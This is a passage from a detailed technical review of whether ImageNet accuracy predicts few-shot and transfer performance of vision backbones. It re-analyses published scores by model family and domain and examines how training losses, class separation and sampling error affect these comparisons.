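The researchers also checked whether their procedure caused the difference. When they applied it to CIFAR-10, one of the datasets from the 2018 study, they found a strong correlation, as that study had. They therefore attribute the difference to the tasks, and suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer better for images from the web than for images from other sources.

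Visual similarity to ImageNet does not predict the results well, though. The slope is steepest for microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, and almost zero for cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs. Fang and colleagues are also more cautious than Luo and colleagues about the cause, saying it is unclear whether researchers have over-optimised for ImageNet.

None of these tasks is few-shot, and no slope is negative. The study supports the claim that ImageNet gains can stop improving transfer at high accuracy, but not that they make it worse.

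### Choosing a backbone with ten images per class

If ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable guide, one alternative is to test many backbones on the task itself. In *Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes*, Guerin, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,322 public backbones. They froze each backbone and trained logistic regression on its features, using ten training images per class. The four datasets contained traffic signs (the German collection also used in Meta-Dataset), flowers, satellite images and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

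One study compared a one-hour search for a backbone with the ConvNeXt, SwinV2 and ViT that Goldblum and colleagues had recommended for general use. The search tried backbones in random order on one GPU and kept the one with the best validation score. On traffic signs, the selected backbone beat the recommended ConvNeXt by about 20 points, the SwinV2 by 22 and the ViT by 7. On flowers, the selected backbone beat the ConvNeXt and SwinV2 by only 0.1 points. The general recommendations were thus close to the best available for flowers but far behind for signs.

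Guerin and colleagues don't calculate a correlation with ImageNet accuracy, so their study can't directly confirm the 2023 finding. But they found that several ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained with labels on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, differed widely in accuracy on the new tasks. These checkpoints share an architecture, so the details of training must matter.

Second, nearest-centroid and logistic-regression scores correlated strongly across the backbones on all four datasets, so Luo and colleagues' result is less likely to depend on their choice of the centroid rule over another simple classifier. The correlation does not show whether the result would hold with fine-tuning.

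Guerin and colleagues also found that testing backbones in order of size, whether smallest or largest first, usually did worse than testing them in random order. They take this as a sign that size does not predict success. However, large backbones take longer to test, so fewer can be tested in an hour, which weakens this evidence.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Like Luo and colleagues, Stevens found that the correlation weakens, and at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Among checkpoints above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation averaged 0.42 over all nine ecology tasks but was below 0.25 on three of them. From the 0.42 average, Stevens estimates that, of two such models, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy will be the worse choice about 30% of the time. The formula for this estimate, ½(1 − ρ), is correct for Kendall's rank correlation, but Stevens used Spearman's, for which it gives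 too low a figure. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the figure is closer to 36%, which is still better than chance.

The most direct challenge comes from *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Luo also led the 2023 study. The paper introduced FewTrans, a benchmark of ten datasets. Most of its tasks have 2 to 15 classes, and all have at most ten training images per class. The researchers fine-tuned all of each backbone's weights on the support set. Fine-tuning is sensitive to its settings, and real few-shot tasks have no spare labelled images for choosing them, so the researchers used a range of learning rates and training lengths and averaged the resulting predictions.

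Five of the datasets also appear in the 2023 comparison. The table shows ConvNeXt-B's lead over ResNet-50 in each study, in percentage points.

| Dataset | 2023: frozen backbone, nearest centroid | 2026: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −4.9 | +4.0 |
| Textures | −5.5 | +4.6 |
| VGG Flower | −2.2 | +6.7 |
| Fungi | −5.7 | +13.2 |
| Quick Draw | +4.2 | +10.3 |

ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both lost in 2023 on all four of the shared datasets where Luo and colleagues had reported that the trend changed direction, but both won on all four in 2026. Over all ten datasets, ConvNeXt-B averages 77.9%, Swin-B 77.6% and ResNet-50 68.9%, the same order as their ImageNet accuracy.

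Better ImageNet models can therefore be much better few-shot learners, including on mushrooms and doodles. The claim that recent progress does not help few-shot classification is too broad unless it is limited to frozen backbones. Fine-tuning is the obvious explanation for the reversal, but the studies' tasks also differed in the number of classes and in whether each class had the same number of images.

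However, FewTrans does not show that ImageNet accuracy predicts few-shot transfer in general. It includes only three supervised backbones trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and two of them are practically tied. Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude that well-tuned models with this training data perform about equally well, apart from ResNet-50, which lacks most of the newer training techniques. This suggests that modern training improves transfer, but that the gains then level off. FewTrans also excludes Omniglot and Traffic Signs, so it provides no evidence against the results for the most unusual domains.

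The reversal could mean that the newer backbones contain useful information that the nearest-centroid classifier does not use. Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025), in *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, show that a frozen backbone can hold more information than its final feature vector contains. Their classifier takes features for separate image patches from several depths of the network and weights them by relevance to the query. On an extended version of Meta-Dataset, it rivalled methods that modify the backbone, while established classifiers on frozen features did substantially worse. Xu and colleagues used both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but their aim was to compare classifiers, so it remains unclear whether backbones with higher ImageNet accuracy hold more of this additional information.

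On Omniglot, the choice of pretraining images may matter more than any improvement on ImageNet. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, trained standard few-shot networks on seven other datasets, from handwriting to medical images, and tested them on Omniglot characters. Accuracy on 20-way 5-shot tasks ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the training dataset. The choice of pretraining images can't explain the differences between the supervised backbones in the 2023 comparison, which all learned from the same ImageNet photographs. But the results do suggest that recognizing unfamiliar characters depends in large part on something ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

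### Architecture, training and the number of examples

For these public checkpoints in the 2023 data, tested with a nearest-centroid classifier, few-shot accuracy does not increase on average with ImageNet accuracy above about 77%. More evidence is needed to show that rising ImageNet accuracy causes the decline in few-shot accuracy.

Thirteen of the 35 checkpoints lie past the point where the curve turns down, including all nine ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models. The curve could therefore combine an upward trend among older models with a separate group of newer models that transfer poorly for reasons unrelated to their ImageNet accuracy. ConvNeXt has the lowest averages in that group, so a large part of the decline may come from one family.

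ResNet and RegNet are more informative because they have checkpoints on both sides of the turn. In each family, the largest model averages about a point lower than the best model below the turn. This is consistent with a real decline, but the evidence comes from few models. Separating the possible causes requires comparing models within families, and checkpoints that share an architecture but differ in training recipe.

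It is also uncertain whether ImageNet gains fail to carry over because few-shot tasks have so few examples. Luo and colleagues describe few-shot classification as a special task that needs a different and much better ability to generalise. But Fang and colleagues found that ImageNet gains stopped helping on several tasks with thousands of training images, so a shortage of examples can't be the only reason.

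Having few training images might still matter for ordinary web photographs. The 2018 study by Kornblith and colleagues included aircraft, birds, textures and flowers, and its average accuracy correlated almost perfectly with ImageNet accuracy. In 2023, Luo and colleagues found a turn in that relationship on the same four subjects with five images per class. However, they also used newer architectures and public checkpoints, and using public checkpoints had been enough to weaken the correlation in the 2018 study. A clean test would keep the 2023 checkpoints, datasets and classifier, and raise only the number of images per class. If the turn then disappeared, few-shot learning would be a special case.

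## What the scores show by model family and by domain

Luo and colleagues published few-shot accuracies on all nine datasets for 35 supervised models. These scores show large differences between model families that ImageNet accuracy does not predict. Leaving out one family can also sharply change the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot accuracy.

### Scores for individual models

The table lists 15 of the 35 models in order of ImageNet top-1 accuracy. "Average" is the mean over all nine datasets, and all figures are percentages.

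| Model | ImageNet top-1 | Average | Fungi | Traffic Signs | Quick Draw | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 67.97 | 75.99 | 70.57 | 72.81 | 65.61 | 93.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.55 | 79.29 | 73.97 | 78.22 | 70.16 | 92.73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.54 | 80.90 | 76.13 | 80.64 | 73.30 | 94.26 |
| VGG-19 | 71.41 | 77.76 | 71.08 | 76.43 | 64.16 | 94.96 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.60 | 80.78 | 74.30 | 79.58 | 71.95 | 94.88 |
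| DenseNet-201 | 75.86 | 81.40 | 73.08 | 81.33 | 73.31 | 94.91 |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 77.63 | 81.49 | 77.66 | 75.89 | 72.26 | 93.84 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.73 | 79.02 | 73.85 | 72.37 | 68.12 | 91.33 |
| ViT-L | 79.50 | 80.34 | 72.07 | 78.21 | 74.53 | 93.85 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 79.79 | 80.37 | 74.37 | 72.06 | 72.41 | 94.24 |
| Swin-T | 80.74 | 80.86 | 74.77 | 76.30 | 73.70 | 94.17 |
| ViT-B | 80.74 | 80.36 | 71.71 | 81.33 | 73.02 | 94.98 |
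| ConvNeXt-T | 81.69 | 78.22 | 65.88 | 77.44 | 72.74 | 94.76 |
| Swin-B | 83.00 | 79.27 | 70.71 | 72.32 | 74.54 | 94.87 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.69 | 76.62 | 66.04 | 72.32 | 69.44 | 94.31 |

VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-L have the two lowest average few-shot scores of the 35 models, though VGG-11 has the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy and ConvNeXt-L has the highest. MobileNetV2's few-shot average is 1.9 points higher than ResNet-152's, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 7.2 points lower.

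### Correlations across all 35 models

The correlations below are new calculations from the published percentages. The last column leaves out the four ConvNeXt models.

| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy, all 35 models | Without ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Quick Draw | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Omniglot | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Birds | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Textures | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| Aircraft | −0.09 | 0.26 |
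| VGG Flower | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Traffic Signs | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Fungi | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| Average of the nine | 0.19 | 0.59 |

Across all 35 models, ImageNet accuracy correlates weakly with average few-shot accuracy. The correlations for individual datasets range from strongly positive to moderately negative, and they aren't consistently higher for datasets that look more like ImageNet. Fungi, which consists of ordinary photographs, has a lower correlation than the doodle and character datasets, whereas under the cautious version of the case for a link it should have a higher one.

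Luo and colleagues' measure of distribution shift doesn't explain the pattern either. Fungi and MSCOCO have almost the same shift (0.080 and 0.083), yet their correlations have opposite signs. Overlap in classes may explain it better, since MSCOCO and Quick Draw both contain many of the objects in ImageNet. A separate experiment by Luo and colleagues offers some support for this. They varied the amount of pretraining data and tested on the same classes in several visual styles. The trends were similar in every style except Quick Draw, so they infer that the choice of classes matters more than the look of the images. Omniglot is an exception, because its correlation is positive although ImageNet has no handwritten character classes.

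In a linear fit to all 35 models, 10 more points of ImageNet accuracy go with a gain of 3.7 points on Quick Draw and 0.9 on Omniglot, but a loss of 1.7 points on Traffic Signs and 2.1 on Fungi.

The figures of 0.49 for Quick Draw and 0.42 for Omniglot seem to contradict Luo and colleagues' finding of "no clear relationship" on these datasets. If the 35 models were independent of one another, the margins of error would run from 0.19 to 0.71 for Quick Draw and from 0.10 to 0.66 for Omniglot, so neither would include zero.

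The Quick Draw correlation depends heavily on which model families are in the sample. It falls to 0.14 without the eight VGG models, which do poorly on both datasets, and rises to 0.73 without the three MobileNets, which do poorly on ImageNet but very well on Quick Draw. "No clear relationship" is therefore a fair description, even though the overall correlation is moderate.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average few-shot accuracy is 0.19 across all models, but it is 0.74 among the 22 models with ImageNet accuracy below 77% and −0.74 among the 13 models above 77%. This is consistent with the rise and fall that Luo and colleagues describe, which a single straight line fits badly.

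### How much depends on ConvNeXt

Only 4 of the 35 models are ConvNeXt models, but leaving them out raises the correlation for the average from 0.19 to 0.59. The correlation rises from −0.38 to 0.11 on Fungi and from about zero to 0.60 on Textures. These models have such a large effect because they have the highest ImageNet accuracies but some of the lowest few-shot scores, and points at the end of a range affect a fitted line most.

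The decline above 77% also weakens without ConvNeXt. For the average, the correlation among the nine remaining models is −0.41, which is compatible with no decline given so few models. On Fungi, the correlation is still −0.72, and Swin-B and the two ViTs score well below the RegNets, so the decline there does not come from ConvNeXt alone.

Leaving out ConvNeXt tests how stable the result is, but the higher correlations without it are not more accurate. Excluding the family removes the cases in which relying on ImageNet accuracy works worst. ConvNeXt-L has the highest ImageNet accuracy of any checkpoint in this collection but the second-lowest average. The better conclusion is that ImageNet accuracy was a fairly good guide among the other seven families and a poor guide to ConvNeXt.

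Other research on predicting transfer has found the same sensitivity. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, compared scores meant to predict which pretrained model will suit a new task. They tested 715,000 variations of the experimental setup, and even small variations changed which score came out best. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) lists the pool of source models among the factors that Agostinelli and colleagues varied, although the target dataset and the evaluation measure had the largest effects. ImageNet accuracy is a simple score of the same kind, so its apparent value is likely to vary with the models and datasets compared.

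### Larger and smaller models in the same family

Comparing models within a family removes many of the design differences that complicate the overall correlation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a smaller to a larger model in each family.

| Smaller → larger model | ImageNet top-1 | Average | Fungi | Traffic Signs | Quick Draw | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
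| VGG-11 → VGG-19 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +3.6 | −1.5 | +1.9 |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-152 | +9.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −5.9 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 | +2.3 | +0.6 | −1.2 | +1.8 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| MobileNetV3-S → MobileNetV3-L | +6.8 | +2.4 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF → RegNetY-32GF | +3.8 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −5.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −3.1 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
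| Swin-T → Swin-B | +2.3 | −1.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T → ConvNeXt-L | +2.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −5.1 | −3.3 | −0.5 |

ResNet is the clearest counterexample to a link between ImageNet accuracy and few-shot transfer. ResNet-152 beats ResNet-18 by 9.2 points on ImageNet, the largest gain in the table, but is slightly worse on average at few-shot classification. In RegNetY, Swin and ConvNeXt, the larger model is also better on ImageNet, but its few-shot average is more than a point lower. The older VGG and DenseNet families and the small MobileNets show gains on both measures.

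The changes are largest on Traffic Signs. Accuracy falls as models get larger in ResNet (78.2% for ResNet-18 to 72.4% for ResNet-152), RegNetY (77.8% to 72.1%), Swin (76.3% to 72.3%) and ConvNeXt (77.4% to 72.3%). The largest models in these four families score within about 0.3 points of one another, even though their ImageNet accuracies range from 77.7% to 83.7%. Traffic Signs accuracy rises with model size in DenseNet (79.6% to 81.3%) and VGG (72.8% to 76.4%).

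In most families, ImageNet accuracy and size increase together, so these comparisons cannot show which of the two matters. The ViTs are an exception because ViT-L is larger than ViT-B but has lower ImageNet accuracy. ViT-L also does worse on Traffic Signs, which is consistent with size being the problem, but one pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

VGG allows a cleaner comparison because Luo and colleagues tested each of four depths with and without batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of a layer during training. Adding it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points and average few-shot accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points at all four depths. Accuracy on Fungi rose by 2.3 to 3.6 points. The improvement on ImageNet did carry over here, although accuracy on Omniglot fell at three of the four depths.

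One can measure the trend within families more generally by subtracting each family's average from its members' scores and correlating the differences. Here, VGG with and without batch normalization count as separate families, as do RegNet's X and Y series. The resulting correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.35 for average few-shot accuracy, 0.05 for Fungi, −0.24 for Traffic Signs, −0.26 for Quick Draw and −0.02 for Omniglot. Without the MobileNets, the correlation for average few-shot accuracy would be 0.16.

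On Quick Draw, the correlation is 0.49 across all models and −0.26 within families. The same reversal appears with just four models. VGG-19 beats VGG-11 on ImageNet but is 1.5 points worse on Quick Draw, and ConvNeXt-L beats ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet but is 3.3 points worse on Quick Draw. Yet the correlation across all four is 0.84, because both ConvNeXts beat both VGGs on both tests.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) explain in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* that it can occur with continuous measurements, such as accuracies, as well as with categories. Accounting for a third variable can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association. In the few-shot scores, accounting for model family reverses the association on Quick Draw and removes the one on Omniglot, where the correlation drops from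 0.42 to about zero.

Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that such reversals are most likely when people draw conclusions about one level from data on another. Someone who has settled on ResNet and is deciding between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 needs the trend within that family. The correlation across all models is more relevant to choosing among families, but it is a poor guide to how large a model to use.

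### Each domain favours different families

On Fungi, the four ConvNeXts score between 65.9% and 67.3%, and every other model scores above 70%. The best is RegNetY-3.2GF at 77.7%. ConvNeXt-T makes about 50% more mistakes than RegNetY-3.2GF, although its ImageNet accuracy is four points higher. MobileNetV2 is third at 76.1%.

The weakness on Fungi seems to depend on freezing the backbone, since ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both beat ResNet-50 on that dataset when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the backbones in 2026.

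On Traffic Signs, all seven DenseNet and MobileNet models score between 79.6% and 81.3%, ahead of every ResNet, RegNet, Swin and ConvNeXt. ViT-B matches the best of them at 81.3%. RegNetY-32GF scores lowest, while the smaller RegNetY-3.2GF is the best model on Fungi.

The eight VGG models take the bottom eight places on Quick Draw, with scores between 62.1% and 66.6%. MobileNetV3-L scores highest at 76.1%, followed by MobileNetV3-S at 74.6%, even though MobileNetV3-S has the lowest ImageNet accuracy of all 35 models (66.1%). VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (70.9% and 70.5%), but MobileNetV2 scores 11 points higher on Quick Draw. Differences in ImageNet accuracy don't explain a gap that large, since a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to only 3.7 points on Quick Draw on the fitted line.

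Omniglot scores vary much less, from 91.3% for ResNet-152 to 95.7% for ConvNeXt-B, because every model does well on five-way tasks with handwritten characters. Even so, ConvNeXt-B's error rate is about half that of ResNet-152 (4.3% versus 8.7%). ConvNeXt has the highest family average on Omniglot and the lowest on Fungi, so the weakness of its frozen features in telling mushrooms apart does not extend to every unfamiliar domain.

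MobileNet is the most consistent family across the four domains. MobileNetV2 beats ResNet-152 by 2.3 points on Fungi, 8.3 on Traffic Signs, 5.2 on Quick Draw and 2.9 on Omniglot. But on MSCOCO, whose classes overlap with ImageNet's, ResNet-152 leads by 3.7 points, so its higher ImageNet accuracy helps there.

### Convolutional networks and transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy

If attention itself helped or hurt few-shot transfer, transformers should differ consistently from convolutional networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. Two pairs of models are close enough in accuracy for this comparison: ViT-L (79.5%) and RegNetY-32GF (79.8%), and Swin-B (83.0%) and ConvNeXt-S (82.8%).

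ViT-L and RegNetY-32GF have nearly the same few-shot average, but ViT-L leads by 6.2 points on Traffic Signs and trails by 2.3 on Fungi. The pattern is reversed in the other pair, where Swin-B trails ConvNeXt-S by 3.8 points on Traffic Signs and leads by 3.5 on Fungi. Quick Draw is the only dataset where both transformers have a sizeable lead, at about two points each.

Transformers also differ from one another in how well they transfer to each domain. Swin-T and ViT-B both score 80.74% on ImageNet, but ViT-B is 5.0 points better on Traffic Signs and Swin-T is 3.1 points better on Fungi. A model's specific family is therefore more informative than whether it uses convolution or attention.

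Family rankings also change between studies. In the 2023 scores, Swin averages 79.8% and ConvNeXt 77.4%, but ConvNeXt did better than SwinV2 when Jeevan and Sethi fine-tuned both on larger training sets. RegNet does well in both studies, so it may be less sensitive to how people use it.

The same architecture can have different ImageNet accuracies with different trained weights. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) lists reference accuracies for several checkpoints from the PyTorch library. For ResNet-18, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, these are 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the figures from Luo and colleagues, a gap too small to affect the comparisons much. But the newer weights for ResNet-50 reach 80.9%, compared with 75.3% for the version Luo and colleagues tested. With the newer weights, ResNet-50 would match ViT-B and Swin-T on ImageNet, so differences between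 families in the 2023 scores may partly be due to training recipes.

### Sampling error and related models

Even with 2,000 tasks per dataset, chance affects each score. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured this error on the same nine datasets with 600 tasks each, using CLIP and DINO, a backbone trained without labels. The margins of error were about 0.9 points on Fungi and Traffic Signs, 0.7 on Quick Draw and 0.4 on Omniglot. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, 2,000 tasks would reduce them to about 0.5 points on Fungi and Traffic Signs, 0.4 on Quick Draw and a little over 0.2 on Omniglot, assuming that the supervised models' scores vary as much from task to task.

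The main differences are much larger than this, so chance in the sampling of tasks does not explain ConvNeXt's deficit on Fungi, VGG's deficit on Quick Draw or the drop from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 on Traffic Signs. It could explain differences of half a point, such as the gain from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 on Traffic Signs.

Lafargue and colleagues point out that these margins leave out a second source of chance, the choice of photographs. Because the tasks reuse the same images, the margins measure only how much a score would change with new tasks drawn from those images. When they let each image appear in only one task, the margin for Fungi roughly doubled, to between 1.4 and 2.0 points. For Textures, which has only 840 test images, it grew from about 0.5 points to around 5.

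How tasks are drawn can change which model scores higher. On Traffic Signs, with logistic regression as the classifier, CLIP trailed DINO by 0.6 points when tasks could share images and led by 1.4 points when they could not. Neither difference was large enough to be conclusive, so a lead of about a point on this dataset is weak evidence that one model is better.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing two models on exactly the same tasks and analysing the difference for each task. If $A$ and $B$ are the accuracies of two models on a random task, then

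$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so the covariance of their accuracies is positive and the difference between them varies less. In one comparison on Traffic Signs, the two models' accuracies had a correlation of 0.675. If both have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $0.65\sigma^2$, which makes the margin of error 43% smaller. Luo and colleagues published only averages over tasks, so readers cannot apply this test to the 2023 scores.

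Two experiments by Luo and colleagues, which used the same classifier and datasets, give a rough check on how repeatable the averages are. Swin-B and ResNet-50 tied at 79.3% in the comparison of 35 models, but Swin-B led by 1.1 points (80.1% against 79.0%) in the separate experiment. The experiments may have used different Swin-B weights, but the discrepancy is a reason to ignore gaps of about a point between averages.

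The margins of error for the correlations across all 35 models are too narrow because related models are not fully independent. Drawing more tasks would make each model's score more precise, but it would not solve this problem.

A stricter calculation counts each of the eight families once, using its average scores. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy is then −0.04 for average few-shot accuracy, 0.43 for Quick Draw, 0.56 for Omniglot, −0.41 for Traffic Signs and −0.61 for Fungi. None of these is statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which with eight points requires a correlation stronger than about 0.71 in either direction.

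## Is the cause the architecture or the training recipe?

A published checkpoint's accuracy depends on both its architecture and its training recipe, which consists of the loss, regularization, data augmentation, schedule and weight averaging. Researchers changed both between ResNet in 2015 and ConvNeXt in 2022, so a ranking of checkpoints can't show which of the two raised ImageNet accuracy or lowered few-shot accuracy.

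This suggests a third view, that ImageNet accuracy may predict transfer well among networks trained with the same recipe but poorly when a comparison mixes recipes. That would happen if some training techniques raise ImageNet accuracy but make the features less useful for other classes.

### The same 16 networks with two sets of weights

The main evidence for this view comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who in 2018 found a correlation of 0.99 for networks they retrained but 0.37 (p = 0.16) for public checkpoints of the same architectures. If there were no true correlation, a sample of 16 networks would still show one of at least 0.37, positive or negative, about one time in six.

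The best public checkpoint for transfer was ResNet-152, with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.8%. It beat NASNet-A Large, which had 82.7%. Kornblith and colleagues traced the weak correlation to differences in regularization, and identified four harmful settings in the Inception recipe, which several other networks had adopted:

- The recipe left out the scale parameter in batch normalization, which lets the network adjust the spread of each feature.
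- Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over all the classes.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the features at each training step.
- An auxiliary head is an extra classifier attached partway through the network during training.

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But with frozen features, the gap in average transfer accuracy between the default Inception settings and the best settings was about as large as the gap between the worst and best ImageNet models in the study.

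Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. On most datasets, the best checkpoint from an Inception v4 run without the regularizers beat every checkpoint from the runs with them. But some regularization helps. Removing weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, substantially lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on every transfer dataset except aircraft.

The retrained networks also had better features in absolute terms. They beat the public checkpoints in 162 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, and the best retrained network had 26% higher odds of a correct answer than the best public checkpoint. Anyone relying on the public weights would therefore have underestimated what the newer architectures could do.

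### Nine losses on one architecture

The 2018 result shows that the recipe matters, but it doesn't show how the recipe changes the features. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied this with a fixed architecture, ResNet-50, in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained it on ImageNet with nine losses or regularizers, eight times each, and tuned the settings for each loss or regularizer.

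The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which converts the network's 1,000 scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. Some of the alternatives add label smoothing, dropout or a penalty on large scores. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax uses only the angle between an image's feature vector and each class's weight vector.

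Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained logistic regression on their features for eight other datasets. They also measured class separation, which describes how tightly features cluster by ImageNet class. The distance between two feature vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and class separation is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

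where $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average distance between any two images. Both averages include each image's zero distance to itself.

Suppose there are two classes with two images each. Class A's features point at 0° and 60°, and class B's at 90° and 150°. The average distance is 0.25 within classes and 0.625 overall, so R² is 0.6. If A's features move to 15° and 45° and B's to 105° and 135°, the class centres stay at 30° and 120°, but R² rises to 0.87.

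When every class has the same number of images, R² is also the share of variance in the normalized features that lies between classes. R² is 0.349 with ordinary softmax, so about 65% of the variance lies within classes, compared with about 36% for cosine softmax. The table lists all nine losses by class separation, with accuracies in percent.

| Loss or regularizer | ImageNet top-1 | Class separation | Food | Birds | Cars | Pets |
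|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalization | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra weight decay on the final layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
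| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Of the nine training losses, softmax has the lowest ImageNet accuracy but produces the best features for food, birds and cars. Cosine softmax scores 0.9 points higher than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on cars. Losses that separate the classes more tend to transfer worse, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation and average transfer accuracy.

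ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer much less consistently. Its correlation with accuracy on cars, calculated from the published averages, is 0.11 across all nine losses and −0.67 when the squared-error loss is excluded.

The Pets dataset is an exception that helps explain the pattern. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so a network that groups ImageNet's classes tightly has already learned to separate most of these breeds. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by discarding the final layer and relearning the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 validation images. Softmax features did worst, and features with much greater class separation did substantially better.

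The effect of greater separation depends more on whether the classes are new than on whether the images look unfamiliar. Greater separation helped on sketches of ImageNet's own classes, where the original cosine softmax networks scored 24.8% and the softmax networks 21.8%. It hurt on chest X-rays, which had new labels. There, softmax features beat all the others on four of five conditions and tied for the best on the fifth.

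The researchers repeated the experiment with Inception v3 and found the same pattern. With the same softmax loss, Inception v3 beats ResNet-50 by 1.6 points on ImageNet, 3.9 on birds and 4.1 on cars, and the two are within about a point of each other on the other six datasets. The gain from a better architecture carried over to some new tasks, while the gains from better losses mostly did not. This fits the third view, although the comparison covers only two architectures.

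Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of ResNet-50s trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in the last third of the network. The choice of loss therefore fully affects few-shot methods that rely on frozen final features.

### Changing one number in the loss

The nine losses differ in several ways, so something other than class separation could explain why they transfer differently. Kornblith and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which they kept cosine softmax and changed only its temperature, $\tau$. Leaving out a small offset for each class, the probability of class $k$ for an image with features $x$ is

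$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_k, x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, x)/\tau)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$.

A cosine can't go above 1 or below −1, so the temperature determines how closely an image must line up with its class before the network can be confident. If the other 999 classes all have the same cosine with an image, the correct class needs a lead of 0.115 to reach 99% confidence at a temperature of 0.01, and a lead of 0.92 at 0.08. At the higher temperature, training therefore pushes every image of a class towards almost the same direction, whatever else is in the picture.

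| Temperature | ImageNet top-1 | Class separation | Birds | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 57.2% | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 53.7% | 51.8% | 87.4% | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 47.6% | 38.6% | 78.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 35.5% | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

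Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 increases ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points and lowers accuracy on cars by 24.3. Someone choosing among these checkpoints by ImageNet accuracy would reject the one with the best features for birds, cars and flowers.

From 0.05 to 0.08, accuracy on cars falls by another 12.9 points while ImageNet accuracy does not change, so higher ImageNet accuracy can't be the cause of that decline. Class separation, however, keeps rising throughout.

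In the row for 0.02, ImageNet accuracy and class separation almost match those of ordinary softmax (77.0% and 0.349), and accuracy on cars is also close (58.5% against 60.3%). So two different losses with similar class separation produced features of similar quality.

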